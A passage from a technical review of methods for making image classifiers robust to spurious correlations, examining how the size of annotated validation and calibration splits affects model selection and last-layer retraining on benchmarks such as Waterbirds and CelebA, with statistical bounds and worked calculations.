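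On CelebA, selection with the smaller splits probably led to the same model as the full set, since the result is 81.1% three times in a row. The test set has 180 blond men, so 81.1% means 146 correct answers, and the 82.2% at one twentieth means 148. The model chosen with the smallest split got those two extra photographs right by luck.

The Waterbirds results for JTT are harder to interpret. Accuracy falls to 84.0% at a fifth, recovers at a tenth and then falls to 76.0% at a twentieth. Each size has only one figure, with no measure of spread, but Li and colleagues later reran JTT with three random seeds and got 86.8% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Retraining alone could produce the first drop. The second is far too large for that, so the smallest split almost certainly led to a bad choice of settings, though a different random twentieth might have led to a good one.

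BAM's accuracy declines more smoothly, by 1.4 points with a tenth of the split and 3.6 points with a twentieth. Its settings matter less than JTT's. In separate tests on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 88.6% and 90.2% as the multiplier $c$ varied from 0.5 to 100, and it was at least 88.4% for any upweighting factor from 70 to 180. Most of the 27 combinations in BAM's search are probably good, so even a poorly informed choice doesn't reduce accuracy much.

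Neither sweep includes average accuracy, so neither shows what happens to the accuracy gap.

### A large split without annotations

Li and colleagues report that tuning on a small annotated validation set was worse than tuning on the full validation set without group annotations. The unannotated version of BAM chooses the model with the smallest difference in accuracy between classes, averaged over all pairs if there are more than two, instead of using worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds this gives 89.1%, which equals the result with a fifth of the annotations and beats those with a tenth (88.4%) and a twentieth (86.2%).

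This is plausible, because the class difference uses every image, and noise in a small annotated split can harm model selection more than using a proxy does. With 266 waterbirds and 933 landbirds, the class difference has a standard error of about 2 points at 90% accuracy, compared with 8 points for accuracy measured on 13 waterbirds on land.

But the proxy can fail. Li and colleagues prove that if all groups have similar accuracy, all classes do too, though the reverse isn't true. Liu and colleagues' ERM network has a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% on Waterbirds, yet its accuracies on the two test classes differ by less than two points, because relying on the background lowers accuracy on both classes about equally. A search that included this network could well choose it. BAM avoids the problem in practice because the criterion only compares models from its second stage, after the upweighting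 has begun. Even so, the class difference fluctuated abnormally on Waterbirds after the first 30 epochs, and Li and colleagues had to add a rule that ignores sudden jumps of more than ten points.

The remark is also based only on Waterbirds, where half of each class in the validation set has the unusual background. In CelebA's validation set, men are only 6% of the blond class, so they have little effect on that class's accuracy. Dropping the annotations on CelebA lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.5% to 80.1% for BAM and from 78.7% to 75.4% for JTT. Li and colleagues didn't test smaller annotated splits on CelebA, so we don't know how small a split would have to be before the class difference did better.

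### Selecting with six images

LaBonte and colleagues use the smallest selection split in these experiments. Their method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), adjusts the last layer on held-out examples chosen without group annotations, for instance those on which two versions of the network disagree. It needs group annotations only to choose among 27 combinations of the number of examples, the learning rate, and the early checkpoint of the network used for the comparison, with three options for each.

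In an appendix, they cut their selection split to 1% of its usual size, leaving six images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. They conclude from the plotted results that SELF is robust to this reduction and keeps more of its performance than deep feature reweighting does.

Six random Waterbirds images include on average 0.7 waterbirds on land, and about 80% of the time they lack at least one of the four groups. A random draw of 99 CelebA images includes on average 0.9 blond men, and about 40% of the time it includes none. A split can't be used to identify the best candidate for a group it doesn't contain. SELF is probably robust because its 27 candidates perform similarly, so the choice hardly matters. The experiment is good evidence that SELF needs little tuning, but it doesn't show that six images are enough to tell a good model from a bad one.

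The comparison with deep feature reweighting is also uneven. Reducing the annotations leaves deep feature reweighting with less data for fitting the last layer, while SELF still has just as many examples for adjusting its own.

### What a guarantee would require

One can calculate how large a split must be to guarantee a good choice. Take a single candidate and a single group with $n$ examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, limits the chance that the measured accuracy $\hat a$ is far from the true accuracy $a$:

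$$P\big(|\hat a - a| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With $H$ candidates and $G$ groups there are $HG$ measured accuracies, and any of them could be off. The chance that at least one is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most the sum of the separate chances, which statisticians call a union bound. If $n$ is the smallest-group count, the sum is at most $2HG\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

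$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2HG/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every measured accuracy is then within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, and so is every candidate's measured worst-group accuracy. The chosen model's measured worst-group accuracy could be $\varepsilon$ too high and the best model's $\varepsilon$ too low, so the chosen model's true worst-group accuracy is at most $2\varepsilon$ below that of the best candidate.

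The table shows the bound for 27 candidates, four groups and a 5% chance of failure:

| Smallest-group count | Error in each score, $\varepsilon$ | Guaranteed maximum loss, $2\varepsilon$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 (a tenth of Waterbirds) | 56.7 points | none |
| 133 (all of Waterbirds) | 17.7 points | 35.5 points |
| 182 (all of CelebA) | 15.2 points | 30.3 points |
| 2,111 (all of CivilComments) | 4.5 points | 8.9 points |

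With 13 examples, the bound is at least 100 points, so it rules nothing out. With the full Waterbirds validation set, the bound still allows an accuracy loss larger than the difference between JTT's good and bad settings. Limiting the loss to five points would require about 6,700 examples from the smallest group.

The number of candidates matters much less than the number of examples because it appears inside a logarithm. But it is often larger than the number of settings, since methods that stop at the best epoch also choose among checkpoints. BAM trains each of its 27 settings on Waterbirds for 360 epochs. If it scores the network after every epoch of the second stage, it chooses among more than 9,000 candidates. That raises $\varepsilon$ by about 30%, as much as losing two fifths of the examples would.

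### Why small splits often work anyway

The bound has to hold for any set of candidates, even one whose errors are as unlucky as possible. Real searches are easier for two reasons.

Good and bad settings are often tens of points apart. In the tuning experiment, the two JTT results on waterbirds on land were 86.7% and 62.5%. If these were two candidates' true accuracies and each candidate were scored on its own random sample of 13 such birds, the better one would get the higher score in about nine draws out of ten. Candidates only a point apart will often be ranked wrongly, but choosing the worse one lowers accuracy by only a point.

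Selection also scores all candidates on the same examples, so an unusually hard sample lowers every score and leaves the ranking largely intact. In the most favorable case, the better model gets right everything the worse one does, plus some more. It can then never lose, and it ties only if the sample contains none of the birds on which the two differ. For 13 birds, the chance of a tie is

$$(1 - 0.242)^{13} \approx 0.03$$

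With seven birds, it rises to 14%. On CelebA, where JTT's two results differ by 40.5 points, nine blond men would give a tie less than 1% of the time. This may partly explain why JTT still worked on CelebA but not on Waterbirds when the split was cut to one twentieth of its size, although one draw from each dataset isn't enough to establish this.

With a small split, adding poor settings to a search can make the final choice worse, because each one has a chance to score well by luck. Suppose one candidate is 90% accurate on the smallest group, 26 others are 75% accurate, and their errors are unrelated. With 13 examples, at least one of the 26 scores strictly higher than the best candidate in about 54% of draws. With 133 examples, this happens in about 1%. A real search should do better than this calculation suggests, because networks trained from the same starting weights on the same images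 share many of their errors.

### The winner's score is too high

The score that wins a comparison overstates the winner's true accuracy on average. Write $\hat a_h$ for the measured accuracy of candidate $h$ on a given group, and $a_h$ for its true accuracy. The highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_h \hat a_h\big] \ge \max_h a_h$$

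The candidate with the highest score is likely to be good, but it's also likely to have been lucky on this sample, and that luck doesn't carry over to new data.

Suppose 27 candidates are all 85% accurate on a group and make unrelated errors. With 13 examples, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. With 133 examples, the best score averages about 91%, which is six points too high. If the candidates' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls to about four points. Choosing the top scorer does no harm here because the candidates are equally good, but its score still overstates its accuracy.

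For worst-group accuracy, this upward bias acts against the downward bias from taking the lowest of several group scores. When the upward bias is larger, worst-group accuracy measured on the split is too high and the accuracy gap is too small, because average accuracy is computed from many more examples and chance raises it much less.

Testing the chosen model on examples that were not used to choose it gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. This is possible in the benchmark papers because their datasets come with separate test sets. A practitioner with only 13 minority examples must either use them all to choose the model, leaving none for an unbiased estimate, or split them and make both the choice and the estimate worse.

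### Two validation examples per minority group

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five methods for correcting a network that relies on a spurious feature when minority examples are scarce everywhere, as they might be in a medical application. Two of the methods are deep feature reweighting and Group DRO. The other three use explainability techniques, which try to identify the features behind a network's decisions.

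Four of the five image datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images each. In the symmetric versions, 98% of each class had the attribute value that matched its label, which left two minority groups with eight training images and two validation images each. The asymmetric versions had one such group. The fifth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept its natural mix of groups, and its test set was only as large as its validation set. The other four had much larger test sets, so their test scores are far more reliable than their validation scores.

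For every method that uses group labels, models were selected by average group accuracy, the plain mean of the four group accuracies. A group with two images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, so one minority image moves the selection score by 12.5 points, as much as 49 images from a majority group of 98. This can make the validation score misleading. In the symmetric version of Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals, the uncorrected network's average group accuracy was 75.0% on the validation set and 55.3% on the test set.

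The clearest sign of trouble came from a second set of experiments, where Delzer and Bender replaced the true group labels with labels inferred by clustering explanations of the network's decisions. Some results improved, even though worse labels should lead to worse models and usually did. On a synthetic dataset of colored squares, the worst-group accuracy of RR-ClArC, which penalizes sensitivity to the spurious feature, rose from 53.6% to 75.2%, although only three of the 1,000 inferred labels were wrong. On a CelebA task about smiling, Group DRO rose from 4.8% to 40.8% with much less accurate labels, while RR-ClArC fell from 32.6% to 12.6%.

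Delzer and Bender think such fluctuations most likely occur because two validation images per minority group are too few for reliable model selection. The arithmetic supports this explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. They never varied the size of the validation set, and training with eight examples per minority group could also produce unstable results. A direct test would keep the trained candidates fixed and choose among them with validation sets of different sizes.

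### A stopping rule that allows for noise

Most selection procedures pick the model with the highest score, however small its lead. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the standard error of the worst group to decide when a drop in accuracy is large enough to matter.

The method builds a tree of classifiers without group annotations. After each round of training, it sends the training examples that the current classifier classifies correctly to an "easy" branch and the rest to a "hard" branch, then trains new classifiers for the branches. The hard branches collect many of the minority examples. On Waterbirds, 82.2% of landbirds on water ended up in the hard branch for landbirds.

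A deeper tree isn't always better, so the method needs a rule for when to stop. It groups the validation examples by the branch to which the tree assigns them after the first split, and takes the lowest accuracy among these inferred groups as a stand-in for worst-group accuracy. If $p^\star$ is the best value so far and $n_w$ is the number of validation examples in the worst inferred group, the tree may go on growing as long as

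$$\text{new value} \ge p^\star - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^\star(1-p^\star)}{n_w}}$$

When the new value falls below this limit, the method stops and returns the tree with the highest value.

For a best value of 85%, the rule allows a drop of 2.2 points if the worst inferred group has 1,000 examples, 7.0 points if it has 100, and 19.4 points if it has 13. A small validation set therefore makes the method more likely to keep a deeper tree. Statisticians often use standard errors for the opposite purpose, to choose the simplest model whose score is close to the best. That would be more cautious here, since a deeper tree has more parameters and fewer training examples in each branch.

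Garg and colleagues call the margin a Wilson tolerance, but the formula is the ordinary normal approximation, which is unreliable for small groups. If the best value so far is 100%, the tolerance is zero, even if that value comes from only a few examples. The rule applies only to the depth of the tree, which has at most three levels. An automated search chooses the other settings by the highest value of the same stand-in, with no allowance for noise.

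The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. JTT, which used annotated validation sets, originally reached 86.7% and 81.1%. Those figures reflect the whole method, not just the stopping rule. Garg and colleagues warn that the rule may stop too early if accuracy falls faster on the inferred groups than on the real ones, an error that more validation examples would not correct.

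## What happens when the split is used to retrain the last layer?

Retraining the last layer needs more minority examples than choosing among finished models, because the held-out data is used to fit thousands of weights. Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice as well with about 13 waterbirds on land as with 133. Thirteen was too few for retraining in experiments by Ye and colleagues, where worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 83.0% with about 13 of these birds to 89.7% with about 27 and 92.2% with about 66.

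### How deep feature reweighting works

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, has six steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on the whole training set, without group annotations.
2. Remove its final layer and run the held-out examples through the rest of the network. With ResNet-50, the standard image network in these experiments, this gives 2,048 features for each image.
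3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Rescale each feature to have mean zero and standard deviation one on this balanced subset.
5. Fit a new final layer to the subset by logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with a penalty on large weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

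For two classes, step 5 solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\big) + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

where $z_i$ is the feature list of example $i$, $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on its class, $w$ holds the 2,048 weights and $b$ is a constant. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues try seven values and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the selection split, before the final fit on the full validation set.

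| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Average, ERM | Average, DFR | Gap, ERM | Gap, DFR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 23.2 | 1.3 |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 48.4 | 3.0 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 16.9 | 7.4 |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 36.5 | 17.1 |

Most of the narrowing comes from the worst group, but on three of the datasets a drop of four to five points in average accuracy contributes too. (The comparison table in Ye and colleagues lists DFR's Waterbirds gap as 2.5 points, which doesn't match the two accuracies beside it.)

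A new last layer can achieve this much because the ERM network has already learned to recognize the birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for one network, and from 38.4% to 94% for another trained without any minority examples. The original last layer gives too much weight to the background, and the held-out data only has to correct those weights.

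But more held-out data can't make up for poor features. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the Waterbirds network from random weights, without pretraining it on ImageNet, DFR reached only 53.9% with the same 133 examples per group. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They instead retrain the classifier on selected features from all layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

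### The smallest group sets the amount of data

Step 3 downsamples every group to the size of the smallest, so the number of examples in each fit is the smallest-group count times the number of groups. Adding examples from the larger groups doesn't increase it. On Waterbirds, each fit uses 4 × 133 = 532 of the 1,199 validation images. On CelebA, it uses 4 × 182 = 728 of 19,867, less than 4%. With half of CelebA's validation set, LaBonte and colleagues count 92 images per group, or 368 in total.

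Averaging over ten draws uses more of the majority images, and it helps. On CelebA, a single fit reached 85% worst-group accuracy and the average of three reached 88.6%. But every draw contains the same blond men, so averaging can't remove the error from having only 182 of them.

An alternative is to keep all the examples and sample the rare groups more often during training. On CelebA's validation set, each blond man would be drawn about 47 times as often as each non-blond woman. Published results for this method differ. Kirichenko and colleagues got 67.7% on CelebA with balanced sampling, against 88.3% with DFR, and concluded that downsampling is essential. LaBonte and colleagues got 87.0% with balanced sampling and 88.1% with a balanced subset, and sampling did about 2.5 points better than the subset on both text datasets. The 20-point difference in the earlier experiment therefore probably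 comes from other details of the training, such as regularization.

Both papers vary the amount of held-out data. Kirichenko and colleagues do so only for ImageNet-9, a task with nine types of object, where they refit the last layer on up to 45,000 images with randomly swapped backgrounds. They plot overall accuracy, not accuracy by group. LaBonte and colleagues compare DFR with SELF across different amounts of group-annotated data, and DFR loses more of its performance than SELF when there is very little. In a separate experiment with class-balanced retraining, they keep the total number of examples fixed and vary how many come from the worst group. Averaged over the four datasets, the first quarter of those worst-group examples produces 67% of the gain over ERM.

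Comparing results across the two papers gives a rough idea of the effect of larger counts. On CelebA, DFR reached 88.1% with about 92 blond men and 88.3% with 182. A variant that excludes all 1,387 of the training set's blond men from feature training and uses them to retrain the last layer reached 89.0%. A fifteenfold increase in the smallest group therefore accompanies a gain of less than one point, or about two of the 180 blond men in the test set. The implementations and features differ, so this comparison could miss a gain of a few points, but it suggests that accuracy rises most steeply below 90 examples.

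### Why a small split overfits

A linear layer with 2,048 weights can fit a small dataset perfectly without learning anything general. If there are no more examples than features, some choice of weights classifies every example correctly whatever the labels are, barring exact linear dependence among the examples' feature vectors. DFR's 532 Waterbirds images are well below this limit, so the layer could fit them even if their labels were random.

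A small sample is risky because features unrelated to the task can differ between the classes by chance. For example, a sample might have 13 waterbirds and 13 landbirds. If the 2,048 features are independent standard normal variables unrelated to the type of bird, the difference between the two sample means has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/13} = 0.39$ for each feature. The largest of the 2,048 differences is typically about 3.6 times that, or 1.4, so at least one useless feature would seem to separate the birds well. With 66 birds of each type, the largest difference falls to about 0.6. Real features are correlated, which reduces the problem, but sample size has the same effect.

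Minority examples matter most here because relying on the background causes mistakes only on them. If there are a dozen of them, the layer can keep relying on the background and use a few accidental features to classify those dozen correctly. It then has perfect accuracy on the calibration split but still classifies new waterbirds on land as landbirds.

Regularization limits this by penalizing non-zero weights. DFR uses an $\ell_1$ penalty, under which a feature keeps a non-zero weight only if it reduces the loss by more than the penalty it adds. Most accidental features don't, so their weights become exactly zero. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. The drop was larger on Waterbirds, which has fewer examples, as one would expect, though two datasets are too few to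 establish a pattern.

LaBonte and colleagues use a fixed penalty on the squares of the weights, which shrinks them without setting them to zero. They report similar performance, so a sparse layer may be unnecessary as long as something keeps the weights small.

Refitting more of the network makes overfitting worse. Kirichenko and colleagues refit increasingly large parts of it from scratch on the same balanced validation data:

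| Part refitted | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| Whole network | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The network in the last row was trained from scratch, so it had to learn its features as well as its last layer from a few hundred images. Fine-tuning all layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet instead gave 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, still about four points below DFR on each.

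### Evidential Alignment

Evidential Alignment (Ye et al.) retrains the last layer without group annotations. It uses an estimate of how uncertain the model is about each example instead of balanced groups.

An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each class. In the first stage of Evidential Alignment, the last layer instead learns to output an amount of evidence $e_k(x) \ge 0$ for each of the $K$ classes. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities:

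$$\alpha_k(x) = e_k(x)+1, \qquad S(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}[p_k(x)] = \frac{\alpha_k(x)}{S(x)}, \qquad u(x) = \frac{K}{S(x)}$$

The predicted probability of class $k$ is its share of the total, and the uncertainty $u$ falls as the total evidence grows. With two classes and no evidence for either, both probabilities are 50% and the uncertainty is 1. Evidence of 8 for the first class and 0 for the second gives the first a probability of 90%, with an uncertainty of 0.2. Evidence of 89 and 9 also gives it 90%, but with an uncertainty of 0.02. The Dirichlet distribution can thus distinguish predictions that have the same probability but rest on different amounts of evidence.

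The loss for this stage is

$$-\log\frac{\alpha_y(x)}{S(x)} + \lambda_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the correct class $y$. The second term discourages overconfidence using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution is from the one with no evidence. Its weight $\lambda_t$ grows to 1 during training.

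In the second stage, each calibration example gets a weight of 1 if the first-stage model $\theta_1$ classifies it correctly and a weight of $u(x)$ if not. The method then retrains the last layer, drawing equal numbers from each class, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(x,y)\,\ell(\theta_2;x,y)\big] + \beta\,\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|^2$$

The second term is a penalty like the one in DFR, except that it pulls the weights toward their values in the old layer instead of toward zero.

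Ye and colleagues say their weighting gives misclassified examples more weight, but their formula gives them less. Since $S(x)$ is never smaller than $K$, the uncertainty never exceeds 1. A misclassified image with evidence of 8 for the wrong class and none for the right one gets a weight of 0.2, a fifth of what a correctly classified image gets. Confident mistakes, which are the most typical errors on minority examples, count least. The code may differ from the formula, but the weighting as printed can't be what makes the minority groups count for more.

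On Waterbirds, Evidential Alignment may do no better than plain class balancing. LaBonte and colleagues got 92.6% worst-group accuracy by retraining the last layer on half the validation set with class balancing and no special weights. Evidential Alignment got 92.2% with the same amount of data. On CelebA, where the validation set isn't balanced within each class, plain class balancing got 73.7% and Evidential Alignment got 84.4%, so some part of the method does help there. In Ye and colleagues' own tests on CelebA, much of the improvement came from the two penalties.

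The penalty on moving away from the old layer also protects less against overfitting than it seems to. The algorithm as written trains the first stage on the training set, but in the experiments both stages used the same half of the validation set. If the first-stage layer has already overfitted those images, staying close to it preserves the overfitting.

### Results by split size

Ye and colleagues varied the share of the Waterbirds validation set in the calibration split from a tenth to a half. The second column below gives the number of images each share would contain, and the third gives how many of them would show waterbirds on land, on average, if the images were drawn at random.

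| Share of validation set | Images | Waterbirds on land | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 120 | 13 | 95.7% | 83.0% | 12.7 |
| 0.2 | 240 | 27 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 360 | 40 | 96.3% | 91.1% | 5.2 |
| 0.4 | 480 | 53 | 96.2% | 91.9% | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 66 | 95.1% | 92.2% | 2.9 |

Worst-group accuracy rises each time the split grows, by 9.2 points in total, and 6.7 of those points come from the first doubling. Going from 13 to 27 waterbirds on land removes 39% of the worst group's mistakes, and going from 27 to 53 removes 21% of the remaining ones.

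The gap follows a different pattern, because it also depends on average accuracy. Each change in the gap is the change in average accuracy minus the change in worst-group accuracy:

| Step | Change in average | Change in worst group | Change in gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | −0.7 | +6.7 | −7.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.3 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | −1.1 | +0.3 | −1.4 |
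| Whole range | −0.6 | +9.2 | −9.8 |

The gap alone can be misleading. The step from 0.2 to 0.3 improved both average and worst-group accuracy by more than a point, but the gap barely changed because the two gains nearly cancel. The step from 0.4 to 0.5 narrowed the gap by 1.4 points, but 1.1 of those came from lower average accuracy. The worst group gained 0.3 points, which is two images if it is one of the two waterbird groups, with 642 test images each. A user who cares about average accuracy at all could reasonably prefer the 0.4 model, despite its larger gap.

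Over the whole range, however, the narrower gap is mostly a real improvement, since 9.2 of the 9.8 points come from the worst group.

It is hard to tell how much of this is noise, because Ye and colleagues give a spread only for the half split, where the standard deviation over three runs was 0.7 points for worst-group accuracy and 0.5 for average accuracy. If the other sizes had the same spread, the last gain of 0.3 points would be indistinguishable from noise, and the 0.8-point gain before it could easily be chance. The spread is probably larger for the smallest split, where a different set of 13 birds could change the result by several points, but the first gain of 6.7 points is unlikely to be noise alone. Average accuracy goes down, up and down again with no trend, and these fluctuations have a large effect on the later changes in the gap because those changes are small.

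The table also covers only one dataset, whose validation set is unusually favorable. Waterbirds balances the backgrounds in that set, so 120 images contain 13 waterbirds on land. With the training set's mix of groups, it would take about 1,140 images to get 13 and about 5,700 to get 66, which is more than the whole training set. The number of minority examples is therefore a better basis for comparing an ordinary random sample with this table than the total or the percentage. The comparison is still only approximate, because such a sample would also have far more majority examples per minority example.

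### Testing the worst-group bound

Ye and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error rate in the worst group. It belongs to a family called PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a classifier drawn at random from a distribution $Q$. Normally $Q$ is concentrated around the fitted model. A second distribution, $P$, has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\max_g \mathbb{E}_Q[R_g] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat R_w] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(G/\delta)}{2\,n_{\min}}}$$

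Here $R_g$ is the true error rate in group $g$, $\hat R_w$ is the weighted average of the groups' error rates on the calibration data, $\alpha$ is the smallest group weight (unrelated to the Dirichlet parameters above), $G$ is the number of groups and $n_{\min}$ is the smallest-group count.

The bound is tightest when the KL term is zero, which would mean that the data had not changed the model at all. In that case, with four groups and a 5% chance of failure, the square root is 41.1 points for 13 examples and 18.2 points for 66. The weights of the four groups add up to one, so $\alpha$ is at most a quarter and $1/\alpha$ is at least 4. A weighted error rate of 5% on the calibration data therefore adds at least 20 points.

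| Smallest-group count | Guaranteed accuracy, no calibration errors | Guaranteed accuracy, 5% calibration errors | Measured accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 | 58.9% | 38.9% | 83.0% |
| 66 | 81.8% | 61.8% | 92.2% |

The measured accuracies satisfy the bound but are far above it. Realistic assumptions would weaken the guarantee further. For example, a KL term of 10 raises the square root to 74 points for 13 examples and 33 points for 66. This version also omits a logarithmic term from the usual form of the theorem, which would raise the two best-case figures to about 49 and 23 points.

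The factor $1/\alpha$ is an artifact of the proof. An earlier step bounds the worst group's true error by the highest group error on the calibration data plus the square-root term. If all four groups have 5% error, that highest error is 5%, but the final bound replaces it with 20%. The final bound is much looser on CelebA, where blond men are 6% of the blond class in the validation set. Under class balancing, their group has a weight of about 3%, so $1/\alpha$ is about 34 and an average error of 3% puts the bound above 100%.

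The bound correctly depends on the size of the smallest group rather than the total size of the split. Its square-root term shrinks quickly at first and slowly later, by 12.6 points as the smallest group grows from 13 to 27 examples and by about 2 points from 53 to 66. The bound doesn't predict the actual accuracies, and it is no reason to prefer Evidential Alignment, because it holds for any classifier and any positive group weights. It also doesn't involve average accuracy, so it can't explain the changes in the gap.

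The KL term suggests a reason for penalizing movement away from the old layer. If $P$ and $Q$ are normal distributions with the same spread, centered on the old and new weights, then their KL divergence is proportional to $\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|^2$, which is the penalty in the second stage. But this argument requires old weights that don't depend on the calibration data. It would apply to the algorithm as written, which runs its first stage on the training set, but not to the experiments, which used the same images in both stages.

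### How the best weights depend on sample size

Downsampling throws away most of the majority examples. An alternative is to keep them all and give the rare ones more weight in the loss, usually by weighting each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) shows that these weights are too small for the rare classes when the last layer has many features relative to the number of examples.

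They study two classes whose features follow normal distributions with the same spread in every direction. The result assumes a squared loss, more examples than features, and large numbers of both. Suppose there are $d$ features, $m$ examples of the minority class and $M$ of the majority class. Written in terms of these counts, the weight on minority examples that makes the two classes' error rates equal is

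$$\rho = \frac{M}{m} + \left(\frac{M}{m}-1\right)\frac{d}{2m-d}$$

The first term is the usual weight, and the second is a correction that grows as $m$ approaches $d/2$ and disappears when the minority class is large. With 20 features, 80 majority examples and 20 minority examples, the usual weight is 4 and the correct one is 7. With ten times as many examples of both classes, the usual weight is still 4 and the correct one is about 4.2.

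If $m$ is at most $d/2$, the minority class keeps the higher error rate at any finite weight, and the best option is to make its weight as large as possible. Adding majority examples can't change this, because the condition depends on the number of minority examples, not the total.

Taken literally, this would rule out weighting on most of the benchmarks, because ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and the minority class would need more than 1,024 examples. But Stromberg and colleagues find that most features of a trained network are redundant, so they count only the dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the features. That gives 3 dimensions for a CelebA task about straight hair and 2 for telling airplanes from trucks.

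They retrained the last layer of a smaller network on random subsets of held-out images, ten times for each size. Airplanes made up 9% of the images in the airplane task, so the usual weight is 10.1. The formula gives a correct weight of 11.4 with 90 images and 21.5 with 20, when a draw includes only one or two airplanes. The plotted results follow this prediction fairly well but are very noisy at 20 images. For a harder task, telling deer from horses, they count 9 dimensions. The formula then has no solution with 20 images, and in the experiments the two error rates were not equal at any weight up to 60.

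The number of dimensions is the weak point. Stromberg and colleagues call their way of counting it heuristic, and the directions in which features vary most aren't necessarily those that distinguish the classes. The advice also depends heavily on this number. With 3 dimensions, the correction is only 13% of $M/m - 1$ for 13 minority examples and 2% for 66. With 2,048 dimensions, no weight would be enough for either. This may help explain the conflicting CelebA results on balanced sampling, which has much the same effect as weighting. If the training procedure lets the layer use most of its 2,048 features, 182 blond men are far too few for weights to work, but a better-regularized layer may effectively use only a handful of them.

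The theory also gives the cost of downsampling. With the balancing weight, the error rate in both classes is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{s^2\sqrt{1-\Delta}}{\sqrt{\Delta+s^2}}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{d}{4}\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

where $Q(x)$ is now the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$, and $s$ is half the distance between the class averages. Downsampling sets $M$ equal to $m$. In the example with 20 features, and with $s=2$, weighting gives an error rate of 5.5% and downsampling 9.1%. Even an unlimited supply of majority examples, though, would only halve $\Delta$ compared with downsampling, which is what doubling $m$ in a balanced sample would do. Twenty more minority examples, with twenty majority examples to match, would therefore be worth as much as all the majority examples in the world.

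The same formula produces a curve much like the one for Evidential Alignment. With 10 features, $s=2$ and balanced classes, the error rate is 6.7% for 13 examples per class, 3.9% for 27 and 2.8% for 66, and more data can't lower it below 2.3%. The first doubling brings 73% of the improvement between 13 and 66, the same share as in the Waterbirds table. The exact match is a coincidence, since the share would be 81% with 20 features, and the theory covers two classes rather than four groups. But we should expect a steep gain followed by a plateau from a linear layer with a modest number of useful features. Where the plateau begins depends on that number as well as on the smallest-group count.

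## Why do some methods need far fewer held-out examples than others?

How much held-out data a method needs seems to depend on how easily chance features of the split can change the final classifier, and on how much the method learns from other data. These seem to matter more than how many quantities the method estimates from the split. Last-layer retraining fits thousands of weights, and thirteen waterbirds on land were too few for it in Ye and colleagues' experiments. One method that fits a single number needs less data. But two other methods compute or fit more numbers than a last layer contains, and they lose little accuracy with thirteen waterbirds on land.

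### One factor per class

Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, leave a trained network unchanged and multiply its score $\hat y_c$ for each class $c$ by a factor $s_c$. The prediction is then

$$\arg\max_c \; s_c\,\hat y_c$$

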